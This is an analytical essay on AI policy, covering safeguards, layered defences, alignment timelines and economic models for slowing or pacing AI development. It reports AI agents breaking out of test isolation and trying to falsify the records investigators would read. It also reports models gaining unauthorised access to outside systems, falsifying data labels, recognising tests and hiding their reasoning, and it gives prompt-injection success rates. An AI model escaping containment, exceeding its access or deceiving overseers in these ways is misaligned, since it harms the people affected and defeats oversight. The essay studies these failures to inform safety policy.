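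Isolation clearly failed here, but the investigation did not establish how often it fails. Three investigators spent six days at OpenAI and needed AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable, to review more than a thousand very long transcripts. One of the three, Ryan Greenblatt (2026) of Redwood Research, explains in a summary with the same title that the agreed scope did not include the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards.

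According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR has since asked for deeper inquiries into whether particular training runs reinforced the bad behaviour and whether the developer's fixes would reliably address the cause. It expects a full inquiry to take weeks or months. Without one, outsiders don't know whether the fixes will prevent another escape by the agents.

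Anthropic is more reassuring about its own models, rating the risk from their misalignment as "low". However, the company is assessing its own product, and Help Net Security notes that Claude models gained unauthorised access to three organisations' systems during tests, after a configuration error left a testing environment connected to the internet. A low rating can still be fair, because a model may misbehave fairly often without being able to do much damage. In that case, the rating depends on the model's limited abilities as well as its safeguards, and will no longer hold when those abilities grow.

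### Whether the methods will hold on stronger systems

Amodei grants that the Hugging Face incident hurt no one and did minimal economic damage, but he thinks a more capable swarm with a similar level of misalignment could have been catastrophic. He fears that within 6 to 12 months such a swarm could take over the entire internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. This is his personal forecast, and he has unusual access to unreleased models.

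People have reason to expect a safeguard to keep working on a stronger model if they understand why it works or have watched it hold up over several generations. Neither is currently true of monitoring written reasoning. The trend from GPT-5.5 to Astra is downward, and OpenAI is still investigating why Astra has so much more control over its reasoning. The company expects that, if similar declines continue, it would soon be much less confident that it can detect many kinds of misbehaviour. It promises not to accept further decline beyond a limit unless it has new ways to show that a model's alignment carries over to new situations.

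Some safeguards are improving, such as defenses against prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a web page or document to hijack an agent that reads it. In OpenAI's tests, the share of hidden instructions that got through fell from 3.77% with Sol to 0.21% with Astra. The security company Gray Swan used harder attacks, allowed 15 attempts per scenario, and estimated that attackers would succeed at least once in 27.0% of scenarios against Sol and 8.5% against Astra. Both tests found a large improvement, but attackers had a much better chance of success in the outside test than OpenAI's figure would suggest.

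Safeguards also have to meet a rising standard, and testers have trouble predicting how fast it will rise. AISI spent five months building a simulated company network that it expected no model released in 2026 to break into. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that the model got in on all 12 attempts, the fastest in 5 hours and 18 minutes. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in every run it finished, while Sol never succeeded. AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) says that these models, too, had their cyber safeguards disabled. Within months, containment that had held against Sol would have faced a model much better at hacking.

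### How much protection the layers give together

Developers answer worries about any one safeguard by pointing to the others. Suppose a company has three layers of protection and each misses 10% of dangerous actions. If the layers fail independently of each other, the share that gets past all three is

0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001, or 0.1%.

If three layers of safeguards each miss 10% of dangerous actions, and their misses are independent, about one in 1,000 dangerous actions gets through. But if all three layers miss the same actions, 100 in 1,000 get through, the same number as with a single layer.

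Reality is probably somewhere in between, and a small overlap already does most of the damage. Suppose that 1% of dangerous actions are of a kind that defeats every layer for the same reason, and that the layers miss the rest independently, so that each still misses 10% overall. Each layer then misses about 9.1% of the ordinary actions, and the total that gets through is

0.01 + 0.99 × 0.091³ ≈ 0.0107, or about 1.1%.

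This is almost eleven times the figure for independent layers, but testing the layers one at a time would not reveal the difference. Adding a fourth layer with the same blind spot would lower the total only to about 1.0%. If the layers were fully independent, a fourth would cut the total from 0.1% to 0.01%. A company with this problem should therefore look for a layer that fails for different reasons, even if that layer is less reliable on its own.

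Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, examined how much overlap to expect among methods for making models aligned in the first place. They compared seven techniques with seven conditions under which a technique might fail:

- The technique costs more, in money or performance, than developers will pay.
- AI capabilities become extreme or jump suddenly.
- Models learn early in training to pretend that they share their developers' goals.
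- AI systems collude with each other.
- Training on a narrow bad task, such as writing insecure code, makes a model misbehave broadly.
- Judging an answer is about as hard as producing it.
- Models draw dangerous lessons from alignment training and apply them in new situations.

| Technique | How it works | Conditions under which it may fail |
|---|---|---|
| Human feedback | People rate a model's answers, and training favours the better-rated ones | 5 of 7 |
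| AI feedback | Another AI does the rating, guided by written principles | 6 of 7 |
| Weak-to-strong training | A weaker supervisor trains a stronger model | 6 of 7 |
| Debate | Two AIs argue opposite sides before a human judge | 5 of 7, 1 unclear |
| Representation engineering | Researchers find and change the internal patterns behind a behaviour | 2 of 7 |
| Scientist AI | Developers build a system that explains and predicts but has no goals of its own | 1 of 7, 2 unclear |
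| Iterated amplification | A person splits hard tasks among weaker AIs, whose joint work trains a stronger one | 2 of 7 |

Human feedback, AI feedback and weak-to-strong training are cheap and easy to add to current models, but they share almost all their weaknesses. Scientist AI and iterated amplification have few of those weaknesses, but they are expensive, and Dung and Mai doubt that private companies in a race would pay for them. The most promising affordable pair is debate and representation engineering. The only weakness they share is that a model can learn dangerous lessons from alignment training. Six of the seven techniques have that weakness. As far as Dung and Mai know, nobody has built debate into a state-of-the-art model.

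The entries in Dung and Mai's table are judgements, not measurements, and they call their analysis highly exploratory. Some entries are debatable even by their own account. For example, they mark iterated amplification in the table as free of the risk that models pretend to be aligned, but suggest in the text that the method may have this problem. They also left out monitoring and pre-release tests, which could catch problems that training misses.

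The evidence from 2026 suggests that those layers share at least some weaknesses. When a model's written reasoning reveals less, both the monitor that reads it and the check for test recognition become weaker. In the Hugging Face incident, agents broke out of isolation and tried to falsify the records that investigators would read, so a single motive threatened both containment and oversight. The evidence on monitors that watch actions is more encouraging. In OpenAI's tests, Astra's actions alone revealed more than Sol's had, even though Astra's reasoning revealed less. Monitoring actions may therefore catch some of what monitoring reasoning misses.

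### Estimates of when alignment methods will be ready

Amodei thinks even an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong, if developers used the time for alignment research. He thought a pause made little sense in 2023, because the models of the time could not deceive or act coherently enough for anyone to learn much from them. Today's models do misbehave in ways that researchers can study. This is a plausible reason to expect faster progress than before, but he gives no measured rate of progress to support his estimate of a year or two. His company would also find a short slowdown much easier to accept than a long one.

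Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) think that even five years might not be enough. They have long argued that methods that work on weaker systems may fail on the first one strong enough to resist correction, and that people may get no second try. Recent incidents give this some support, because the agents that attacked Hugging Face had gone through alignment training. But the incidents also count against the strongest version of the argument, since people noticed these failures and could study them. The two sides disagree about whether people will have the same chance after later failures, and tests on today's models cannot settle this.

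Other people expect AI to do most of the alignment research, which could compress years of work into months. Their best evidence is Anthropic's August 2026 report that automated researchers (AI systems that carry out research tasks) mitigated all ten of the alignment failures they targeted. Those failures were already known, however. According to Help Net Security, AISI describes the detection of new kinds of failure, which no earlier model has shown, as an urgent and open technical question.

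Automating research also requires AI models that people can trust. In its tests, AISI found no case of Astra sabotaging safety research. In Apollo's simulated research task, Astra falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs, whereas Sol had done so in 36 of 100. But OpenAI warns that if a model deliberately did poor safety research, its actions alone might not show whether it was unwilling or unable to do better.

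Even if automation works, it could also fail to close the gap. Suppose an alignment method needs ten more years of research at today's pace, and the AI systems that need it are three years away. If automation makes both alignment and capabilities research five times faster, the method takes two years and the systems arrive in about seven months. The period without a safeguard shrinks from seven years to just under a year and a half. To eliminate it, alignment research would have to speed up much more than capabilities research. Nobody has yet measured how much a given amount of safety research lowers the danger.

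Finally, some researchers doubt that a general solution exists. They can point to the mathematical limits that Großmann collected and to Marcus Arvan's 2025 argument, which Dung and Mai cite, that perfect alignment is provably impossible. Proofs are stronger evidence than anything the other camps have, but these are of little help in estimating how long it would take to build a monitor good enough for a particular hospital.

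The camps disagree partly because they mean different things by "ready". Amodei means a large reduction in risk, MIRI means safety for systems far more capable than people, and the sceptics mean proof. Anyone who asks for a date therefore needs to specify the safeguard, how capable the system will be and how many failures they would accept. Even then, they would have no precedent for estimating the time, because people have never aligned a system more capable than themselves.

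The range of plausible timelines is narrower for some safeguards than for others. If the improvement from Sol to Astra continues, defences against prompt injection could meet a demanding standard within a few model generations. A method for keeping a self-improving system aligned could take two years, take twenty, or never arrive, and no measurement available in late 2026 rules out any of these outcomes.

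## Deciding whether an interim measure is justified

An unfinished safeguard is a reason to consider an interim measure, but it does not justify one. Most new technologies have some unfinished safeguard, and a government that restricted all of them would give up a lot of good for very little safety. An interim measure is justified if it meets five conditions:

1. The harm would be grave and hard to reverse.
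2. Developers will not prevent it on their own, because other people bear the cost or because competition punishes caution.
3. The measure lowers the same risk by means that are available now.
4. The time or protection it gains helps to finish the safeguard.
5. No cheaper or more reversible measure would do as well.

The evidence has to be stronger for heavier measures. A duty to report accidents needs much less support than a ban.

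### What the conditions require

Whether people can undo a harm matters as much as its size. After the Flash Crash of 2010, a sudden fall in share prices in which automated trading probably played a part, regulators introduced circuit breakers that halt trading. Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor cite this as good regulation in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). Waiting until after the crash to act was acceptable because markets recovered. Engineered viruses are different because, as Fist and Khan warn, defenders might not be able to develop or deploy protection in time to stop an AI-enabled attack.

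Developers have weak reasons to prevent harm that falls on others. Noam Kolt (2024), a legal scholar, notes that AI companies are unlikely to bear the social cost of the harm they cause and face heavy pressure to outpace each other. Homeland Security Newswire compares them to Boeing, which hid the limitations of its 737 Max under pressure to catch up with Airbus.

AI companies sometimes hold back. OpenAI paused training of its most capable model for just over two weeks before releasing it, according to *Anthropic's Dario Amodei calls for slower AI race* in The Indian Express. Anthropic has promised not to use a model that advances the frontier for research on improving future models in the first 14 days after training it.

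In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, the mathematician Olle Häggström (2026) calls Anthropic's waiting period hopelessly inadequate. He supposes that a self-improving AI would need six more generations to reach a dangerous level. Six waiting periods would total 84 days, whereas Amodei thinks a year or two would greatly reduce the risk. Anthropic describes the wait as an experiment and a small first step, so it may do more later. For now, comparing 84 days with a year gives a rough idea of how much a cautious company will do alone.

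A measure must also lower the risk that the missing safeguard was supposed to lower. The Washington Free Beacon's *The Perils of Pausing AI* argues that pauses and treaties cannot do this. It points out that four more countries have acquired nuclear weapons since the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, and that Chinese hackers have already used a freely downloadable AI model to break into Taiwanese government websites. The first point is weak because we can't judge the treaty's effect without knowing how many countries would have acquired nuclear weapons in its absence. The second is strong for hacking with models that anyone can already download, but it has little bearing on self-improving systems that nobody has built yet. A government therefore has to judge separately for each risk whether a measure would lower it.

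Delay is useful only if someone uses the time. Amodei would use it for better day-to-day operations, alignment, interpretability and testing, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*. Protective measures can also help improve safety methods. In the hospital example, each sabotage attempt that a technician catches gives researchers a test case for the monitor.

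Finally, a government should compare each measure with less restrictive ones. If technicians can keep the hospital agent from doing serious damage, banning the agent is not justified, even though a ban would also prevent the damage.

### The case for restraint

Carlsmith bases his case on the fact that safety progress takes time. At each stage of AI development, people need to learn how to make the next stage safe before they build it. If they run out of time at a stage where failure is fatal, they do not get another attempt. AI systems can do much of the research, but they also need time.

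Carlsmith's three factors depend on each other. Good risk evaluation shows that a safeguard is late, but this is of little use if society can't slow down, and slowing down without making safety progress only postpones the danger.

He is most confident about what he calls "building the brakes", which means creating the option to restrain AI development in case stronger evidence shows a need for it. Creating the option sacrifices much less than a slowdown would, but it takes time, so a government that waits for the evidence may be unable to act on it. The main drawback is that whoever holds the power to stop AI development could misuse it.

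Carlsmith also criticises allies who sometimes talk as if restraint were worthwhile even when the risk is 1% or less, without asking how fast safety research is lowering that risk. They may also demand formal proof or near-total consensus before development resumes. He thinks such high standards are a mistake because other dangers, such as pandemics and nuclear war, continue during a pause.

Katja Grace of the research group AI Impacts argues from an asymmetry: too little regulation of AI would cost far more than too much. A simple calculation shows how far this argument goes. Suppose that a rule costs *C* whether or not the danger is real, that the harm *H* would happen with probability *p*, and that the rule would prevent a share *s* of it. The rule is worth having if

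*p* × *s* × *H* > *C*.

If the harm would be 100 times as large as the cost of the rule, and the rule would prevent all of that harm, the rule is justified when the probability of harm is above 1%. If the rule would prevent only a tenth of the harm, the probability has to be above 10%. A large gap between harm and cost therefore supports effective rules much more strongly than rules that merely express concern.

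In *Matthew Barnett's Shortform*, the AI researcher Matthew Barnett sees the opposite danger, over-regulation. He thinks societies generally regulate technology too heavily and expects the same with AI, so campaigning for more rules would push society even further past the best level. But his claim about which mistake is more likely doesn't answer Grace's claim about which would do more damage. If over-regulation were nine times as likely as under-regulation but did a hundredth of the damage, under-regulation would still account for most of the expected loss.

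Barnett's argument is stronger if over-regulation is also hard to reverse. California's bar on reactors has lasted fifty years, and Carlsmith worries that an international slowdown could concentrate power permanently. Grace's asymmetry alone could also justify restricting almost any technology, since people can imagine a catastrophe from almost all of them. So a government needs some evidence of the danger, such as the Hugging Face incident, before it uses her argument to defend a costly rule.

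### Objections and replies

Delay harms people who would have benefited from the technology sooner. Amodei's father died of a disease that became curable a few years later, and Amodei believes AI could cure most major diseases within 5 to 10 years. The philosopher Nick Bostrom has argued that only a fairly short delay would benefit people alive today.

Carlsmith accepts that delay does some harm but thinks the first few years would usually be worth it. He puts the average person's risk of death at about 0.75% a year and the risk of an existential catastrophe unrelated to AI at about 0.1% a year. Even if safe superintelligence would eliminate both, another year of delay is justified if it lowers the risk from misaligned AI by between 0.1 and 1 percentage point. He thinks that would be easy to achieve for years, though maybe not for decades. But his calculation assumes a slowdown that works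 perfectly and has no side effects. A partly effective slowdown would have to lower the risk just as much to be worthwhile, and would be less likely to do so.

**Governments may write rules before they understand the danger.** Dean Ball, who worked on the Trump administration's AI Action Plan as a White House staffer, told Robert Wiblin on a podcast that democratic government is "sort of meant to be reactive".

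The history of encryption policy gives his view some support. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026), Kapoor and Narayanan write that the US government once restricted exports of encryption software and wanted a back door into private communications, because it feared that encryption would help criminals. Courts and later administrations rolled back the restrictions, and encryption now protects online banking and shopping. Some AI proposals were also poorly targeted. The blogger thezvi, in *On The Adolescence of Technology*, supports AI safety rules but says that several early ones set their compute thresholds too low.

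The reply is that a government can react to a disaster only if it is still able to act afterward. Governments without prepared rules also tend to improvise. Fortune (2026) reports that in the summer of 2026 the Trump administration restricted frontier models with few rules and little transparency. Anthropic had to suspend two models for several weeks, and OpenAI had to delay the full release of GPT-5.6. People who object to hasty rules should therefore want governments to prepare rules in advance, with a procedure for revising them like the one the National Institutes of Health used for gene splicing.

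**Companies may propose rules that serve their own interests.** In June 2026 Anthropic called on the major AI laboratories to slow or pause development. Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026) notes that Anthropic had reportedly filed for a stock market listing days earlier, at a valuation near $1 trillion. A pause that keeps every company in its current position benefits the companies already in the lead.

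Gabriela Ramos, a former senior UNESCO official, welcomes Amodei's call for a slowdown but suspects that his plan could pre-empt government regulation. She asks who would choose the "embedded evaluators", the outside inspectors he wants to place inside AI companies. She points out that an agreement among rivals to restrict production could violate antitrust law. She proposes that governments call the slowdown themselves and build their own capacity to oversee it.

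A company's warning can be true even if the company is self-interested, but its self-interest is a good reason to let someone else decide which companies an interim rule covers, who inspects them and when the rule ends. Giving these decisions to a public regulator would help, though companies can influence regulators too, particularly when they employ most of the experts.

**AI may be a normal technology.** This objection challenges the need for drastic measures more than it challenges any particular rule. Narayanan and Kapoor use "normal" for technologies such as electricity, which transform society, but over decades and under human control. They point out that 40% of American adults used generative AI in August 2024, but it accounted for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. In risky fields such as medicine, safety requirements slow adoption further. They expect most benefits and risks to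 come from using AI rather than developing it, so they think institutions will have time to adapt.

Kapoor and Narayanan argue that drastic restrictions would make things much worse. They say that freely available models lag the best ones by only months, so a government determined to stop dangerous capabilities from spreading would have to keep adding controls. It might start by restricting new releases, then restrict open models, and eventually decide what researchers may publish. They prefer to make society more resilient, for example by helping hospitals and power grids repair their software.

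The essay *AI Is Not Normal Technology* replies that gradual early effects don't show that later effects will resemble those of past technologies. Its author still thinks some of Narayanan and Kapoor's policy conclusions may be right, because slowing down could weaken a country's defences.

The Hugging Face incident is a more concrete problem for the view that risk comes mainly from use. It happened during a test, before the main model involved had been released, so slow adoption by hospitals and offices could not have prevented it. However, the damage was minimal and people could study what had gone wrong, as is usually the case in accidents with normal technologies. The incident supports closer control of AI development inside companies, but it does not by itself justify control over everything they publish.

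### Whether an interim measure weakens the drive to finish the safeguard

Once technicians check everything the hospital agent does, the company may lose interest in developing its monitor, since the hospital is protected, the product sells and research on the monitor is expensive. This is a serious worry because the temporary measure would then prolong the problem it was meant to manage.

Reactor companies and carmakers developed their safeguards under pressure from rules, but California's ban on new reactors has not produced a waste repository. These cases suggest that an interim measure keeps pressure on a company to finish a safeguard if the company bears the measure's cost and can earn relief by finishing. But there are too few cases to establish this, and each safeguard had other causes. Reactor companies, for instance, also wanted to build near their customers.

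There is even less evidence for AI. OpenAI held back its largest planned training run while it put new guardrails in place, which gave it a strong reason to finish them. But its decision to release Astra suggests that progress on one safeguard can make a company more willing to accept the decline of another. Neither example shows how companies would respond to a government-imposed interim measure, and nobody seems to have measured that.

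A restriction can also directly hinder the research. Critics of a pause have argued that it would force alignment researchers to test their ideas on older, weaker models, where they might not see the failures that matter. Carlsmith would avoid this by allowing alignment research on real systems during a slowdown and approving new development once it meets a safety standard.

Some supporters of a halt do not want alignment research to continue. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI think humans at their present level of intelligence should not attempt alignment, and would use the halt to make people smarter first. Carlsmith expects most ways of doing this to take more than a decade. He also thinks abandoning technical work would be a mistake, because the work could help in many scenarios, with or without a slowdown.

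A government can reduce the danger by making the company pay for the temporary protection. The company then saves money once the monitor works, because it no longer has to employ the hospital's technicians, whereas if taxpayers employ them, it can leave the monitor unfinished indefinitely.

### Low-regret measures as a middle position

The Institute for Progress wants the US government to prepare for a slowdown without yet deciding that it needs one. Fist, Khan and colleagues, in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, say they are not certain that the benefits of pacing outweigh its drawbacks. They would therefore accept only measures that meet five criteria:

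- The measure targets only AI development that could cause serious and irreversible harm.
- It slows the spread of existing AI as little as possible, and ideally speeds it up.
- It costs little, or has clear benefits, even if automated AI research and its dangers prove unlikely.
- It does not systematically put more cautious companies and countries at a disadvantage.
- It does not create a regulatory apparatus that people are likely to misuse, for instance to concentrate power in a few companies.

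They found 23 measures that pass, in areas ranging from transparency to diplomacy. One example is a law on reporting incidents. The FRONTIER Act, a bill introduced in July 2026, would require developers to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, including those involving a model they use only internally. Such reports would be useful even if AI never learned to improve itself.

If the danger became serious, Fist and colleagues would redirect AI research rather than stop it altogether. The government would set thresholds in advance, and a company that crossed one would have an incentive to move resources from its riskiest research to work that makes automation safer or spreads existing AI more widely.

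The Institute for Law & AI (LawAI) similarly argues for keeping options open. It assumes that transformative AI could arrive within ten years, that its abilities and risks are profoundly uncertain, and that the government will inevitably oversee it to some degree.

The weakness of both positions is that measures chosen because they have little downside if the danger isn't real may be too weak if it is. The government learns what happened to the hospital from a 72-hour report, but the report doesn't stop the sabotage. Low-regret measures are therefore a good minimum while the evidence is unclear, and they help a government judge whether the danger is serious enough to justify stronger ones. Once a company is about to sell an agent that could shut down hospitals, the government also needs measures that work immediately.

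### The 2023 letter

The six-month pause proposed in the March 2023 open letter did worse on most of the five conditions than a slowdown in late 2026 would.

| Condition | Six-month pause in 2023 | Slowdown in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Grave harm that is hard to reverse | Expected from later models, with little direct evidence | Still a forecast, but agents have broken out of tests |
| Developers won't prevent it alone | Probably met, given the competition | Largely met, since companies have held back only briefly |
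| Lowers the same risk now | Only by postponing stronger models | Could also restrict the use of AI to improve AI |
| Helps to finish the safeguard | Disputed | More likely, but unmeasured |
| Nothing lighter would do | Doubtful, since few governments had tried lighter rules | Depends on how heavy the slowdown is |

Amodei did not sign the letter. He thinks a pause made little sense in 2023 because researchers could have learned little in the extra time. He compares studying alignment in the models of that time to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria, but calls today's models "an almost endless gold mine of insight".

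There is a good argument that a delay is more useful when researchers have models that show the failures they need to study. Suppose AI reaches a critical level in 2029. A six-month pause in 2023 would have delayed that by six months, but researchers would have spent the extra time with GPT-4. A six-month slowdown now would cause the same delay and give them the extra time with models that cheat and break out of tests.

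However, he goes too far in saying that a pause made little sense. *Written Testimony of Dario Amodei, Ph.D* (2023), which he gave to the US Senate four months after the letter, describes Anthropic's alignment research. That research included constitutional AI, a way of training a model to follow written principles, which researchers developed before they had models capable of serious deception. Governments could also have used six months to set up testing bodies and reporting rules, which do not depend on how advanced the models are. But they had more than three years to do this without a pause, and in July 2026 the employees still complained in their letter that the tools for a slowdown were missing. A six-month pause in 2023 would probably have changed little unless governments had committed to using the time.

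A bigger problem is that Amodei's reasoning gives no point at which to stop waiting, since researchers will probably learn even more from next year's models than from this year's. AI Impacts' *Let's think about slowing down AI* lists a version of this idea among the common objections to a slowdown. In this version, safety work may be best done just before dangerous AI arrives, so developers should get as close to it as they can. This works only if they can tell how close they are. AISI's testers recently misjudged how soon a model would break into their simulated network, so a government that waits for the most informative moment could easily miss it.

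Amodei therefore needs to justify slowing down now by the danger as well as by the research opportunity. In January 2026 he wrote that the world was "considerably closer to real danger" than in 2023, as SiliconANGLE (2026) reported, and the break-outs that summer made this claim more credible. His preference for a slowdown in 2026 over a pause in 2023 is reasonable on those grounds, although the earlier pause would have been more useful than he suggests.

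## Deciding when the safeguard may come late or never

A slowdown is worth more if researchers finish the safeguard while it lasts, but nobody can promise that they will. A government is therefore uncertain about both how dangerous the technology is and whether the safeguard will arrive, and evidence about one may reveal little about the other. The rules on gene splicing loosened largely because the danger came to look smaller, whereas California's ban on new reactors has lasted because the safeguard it requires has not arrived.

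### A break-even rule

Suppose a government is considering a one-year halt to the training of stronger AI models. Three quantities describe what the halt might achieve:

- *q* is the chance that the safeguard arrives during the halt.
- *d* is the cut in the probability of catastrophe if it does arrive, in percentage points.
- *e* is the cut if it does not. This can be negative, for instance if a more reckless developer catches up in the meantime.

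On average, the halt lowers the probability of catastrophe by *qd* + (1 − *q*)*e*. To compare this with the cost of delay, the government has to put both on one scale. If the catastrophe would be a loss of size *L* and the delay costs *C*, the halt pays if

[*qd* + (1 − *q*)*e*] × *L* > *C*.

Dividing by *L* turns the cost of delay into *c* = *C*/*L*, the number of points of catastrophe risk that would be as bad as the delay. The halt then pays if

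*q* > (*c* − *e*) / (*d* − *e*).

If *d* = 10 points and *e* = −1 point, the halt lowers the risk when *q* exceeds 1/11, or about 9%. If the delay has drawbacks equivalent to 2 points, *q* has to exceed 3/11, or about 27%, to justify the halt. So a safeguard that will probably not arrive in time can still justify a halt, because success would lower the risk by ten times as much as failure would raise it.

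The value of *d* depends on how likely the technology is to be dangerous. Suppose that chance is 20%, and that if the technology is dangerous, the safeguard would cut the probability of catastrophe from 50% to zero. Then *d* is 10 percentage points. If new evidence halves the 20%, *d* and *e* also halve, and with the same cost of delay, *q* has to exceed about 45%. Evidence that the technology is less likely to be dangerous can therefore justify ending a measure even if the safeguard is no closer.

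The rule can mislead anyone who estimates *q* and *d* separately, because the two are probably linked. If alignment is hard, the danger is large and the safeguard is unlikely to arrive soon. Suppose alignment is equally likely to be easy (*q* = 50%, *d* = 2 points) or hard (*q* = 4%, *d* = 18 points). The cut is 1 point in the easy case and 0.72 points in the hard case, which averages 0.86 points. Multiplying the average *q* (27%) by the average *d* (10 points) gives 2.7 points, more than three times as much.

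Safeguards also rarely arrive all at once, so a halt may be worth something even if it ends with a half-finished monitor. The value of *q* depends on the design of the halt. A longer halt gives researchers more time but costs more, and one that keeps them away from the newest models could lower *q*. Finally, the rule treats the halt as a single decision, although a government can shorten or extend the halt as it learns more.

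### Option value

In the 1970s, economists studying whether to build on wild land worked out the value of being able to decide later. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, found that efficient policy will generally restrict an activity somewhat if its environmental costs are uncertain and irreversible. Claude Henry reached a similar result the same year.

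Suppose a dam would bring a net gain of 100 if the valley behind it turns out to be ordinary and a net loss of 80 if it turns out to be precious, and that both are equally likely. Building the dam now is worth 10 on average, so a planner who must decide today should build it. But if a year of study would settle the question, the planner can wait and build only if the valley is ordinary. Waiting is worth 50 on average, minus the benefits lost during a year without the dam, because it keeps open the choice not to build.

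The OECD calls this quasi-option value and says it requires uncertainty, an irreversible step and an opportunity to learn. If nobody studies the valley during the year, the planner gains nothing by waiting.

Option value can also favour going ahead with a technology, because policies have irreversible costs too. The OECD gives the example of equipment that has only one use. *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics* (Fisher, 1997) links option value to a parallel theory of business investment, in which a company has reason to delay investing in a project it cannot reverse. A government should hesitate for the same reason before forcing an industry to rebuild its data centres.

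Both continuing AI development and halting it can have irreversible effects. Nobody can recall a model's weights once a developer has published them, which is a reason to wait. But during a halt, people could die of diseases that AI would have helped cure, and an agency with the power to stop large computations everywhere might be hard to dissolve. Anyone who defends a halt because it "keeps our options open" therefore needs to compare the options it preserves with the ones it closes.

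In *Radical Optionality*, Winter and Bullock use the idea to argue for early action. Their argument is convincing for measures such as training inspectors, whom a government can dismiss if the danger passes, but less convincing for measures that are themselves hard to undo.

### Gradual adoption while society learns

Three economic models address how fast society should adopt a risky technology while still learning about the harm. Their conclusions differ mainly because they assume different sources of learning.

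Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, assume that people learn over time whether a new technology is dangerous. In their model, every sector of the economy can switch from an old technology to a new one that improves faster. The new technology may turn out to have disastrous uses. If it does, some sectors that have switched cannot go back, and the damage grows with the technology's abilities. Each year without a disaster makes people a little more confident that none is coming.

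The best policy is then to adopt the technology slowly at first and faster later. In one numerical example, there is a 20% chance of a disaster, which would take 20 years on average to appear. The damage would be one to five times a sector's output, and half of the sectors that had switched could not switch back. Full adoption should take about 40 years if the new technology grows by 2.6% a year.

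The model's most surprising result is that full adoption should take almost 60 years if the technology grows by 3.8%. A faster-growing technology would do more damage in a disaster, and it is so valuable in the long run that a short delay matters little. Solving the model's adoption condition for individual sectors shows that the extra time falls in the most dangerous ones, which should switch after 59 years instead of the roughly 43 for the slower technology. The safest sectors should switch sooner, after only 9 years instead of about 18. So even in this model, faster progress doesn't justify holding back in every sector.

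Companies would adopt the technology too fast because they bear only part of the damage. A tax on each sector could correct this if the government knew enough to set it. Otherwise, Acemoglu and Lensman suggest a regulatory sandbox, which lets low-damage sectors choose freely and bars the others from adopting the technology until a set date. Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, also doubt that taxes suffice, since a regulator cannot observe what developers expect to go wrong. They propose that the regulator either allow immediate release or require a trial, and decide after a trial whether to release or withdraw the system.

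In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, people learn whether they needed a safeguard, but nobody develops one, so the model leaves out uncertainty about whether or when a safeguard will arrive. It also makes learning too easy for the case of AI. Ten years without harm from the same machine are good evidence that it is safe, but a similar record from weaker AI systems is much poorer evidence about a stronger one.

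### When people learn only by using the technology

Gans (2025), in *How learning about harms impacts the optimal rate of artificial intelligence adoption*, assumes the opposite, that harms are discovered only when people use AI. This generally favours faster adoption. In his two-period model, the chance of discovering a harm in the first period equals the share of possible users who have adopted AI.

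As a made-up example, suppose full adoption brings a benefit of 1 per period, harmful AI would do damage of 4 per period, and there is a 28% chance that AI is harmful. Without learning, society should not adopt AI, because the expected damage of 1.12 is larger than the benefit. With learning, the undiscounted expected value over both periods is as follows.

| Adoption in the first period | If people can withdraw AI later | If they cannot |
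|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 |
| 40% | +0.17 | +0.03 |
| Full | +0.60 | −0.24 |

If people can withdraw the technology, they should adopt it fully even though they expect a loss in the first period, because what they learn is worth more than the loss. If they cannot withdraw it, full adoption is a mistake, but a limited trial is still slightly better than not adopting it at all. Irreversibility has the opposite effect on an optimist, who would have adopted AI fully anyway and now has a reason to start more slowly.

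The alternative is for researchers to find the harm without releasing anything, which Gans calls "lab learning". He thinks it works when a system behaves in the laboratory as it would in the world, and less well when the harm depends on how people respond to the system.

Learning from lab tests is less reliable when AI models recognise the tests, which strengthens Gans's case for learning from real use. But his case depends on being able to withdraw the system, which is doubtful for an agent that can copy itself or break into other companies' computers. For the hospital agent, a trial in a few hospitals with a manual backup fits his model well. For a self-improving system, perhaps neither kind of learning is safe.

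### Adaptive speed limits

In *Technology Speed Limits*, Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026) allow for learning both from using a technology and from waiting. In their model, a regulator faces a company that may know more than the regulator and is more willing to take risks, either because other people bear much of the harm or because the company would take a disproportionate share of the gains. The technology is either good or bad, and nobody can scale it back.

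The regulator works out how fast it would expand the technology if it were in charge and had only its own information, then makes that pace a cap. The company may expand more slowly, and the cap changes as evidence comes in. In the hospital example, a regulator might allow the agent in up to 10 hospitals in the first year and 50 in the second, unless technicians find sabotage.

Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that, under their assumptions, this gives the best possible worst-case guarantee, whatever the company knows and however much it likes risk. If the company learns nothing extra, it will usually expand to the cap, and the regulator gets the path it would have chosen itself. If the company stops at four hospitals although it likes risk more than the regulator does, it has probably learnt something bad, and stopping benefits society too. The regulator therefore never does worse on average than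 if it had run the programme itself.

An adaptive speed limit has another advantage when it may have to last a long time. Of the rules with this guarantee, it is the only one the regulator never has reason to replace partway through, provided the technology grows in a finite number of steps. California's air regulator set quotas that it later preferred to abandon, and manufacturers could foresee this.

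The worst case deserves this much attention because other rules can fail badly in it. In *Robust Technology Regulation* (2024), an earlier paper that assumes information comes only from use, Koh and Sanguanmoo found that there is no limit to how badly some flexible rules without the guarantee can perform.

They also sketch a version in which the technology can turn from bad to good over time, for example because safety research succeeds, and in which this gets no easier as the technology grows. An adaptive speed limit is still the best rule in that version, but the regulator has to estimate how likely the research is to succeed at each stage, and nobody knows that probability. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, builds his model around this unknown.

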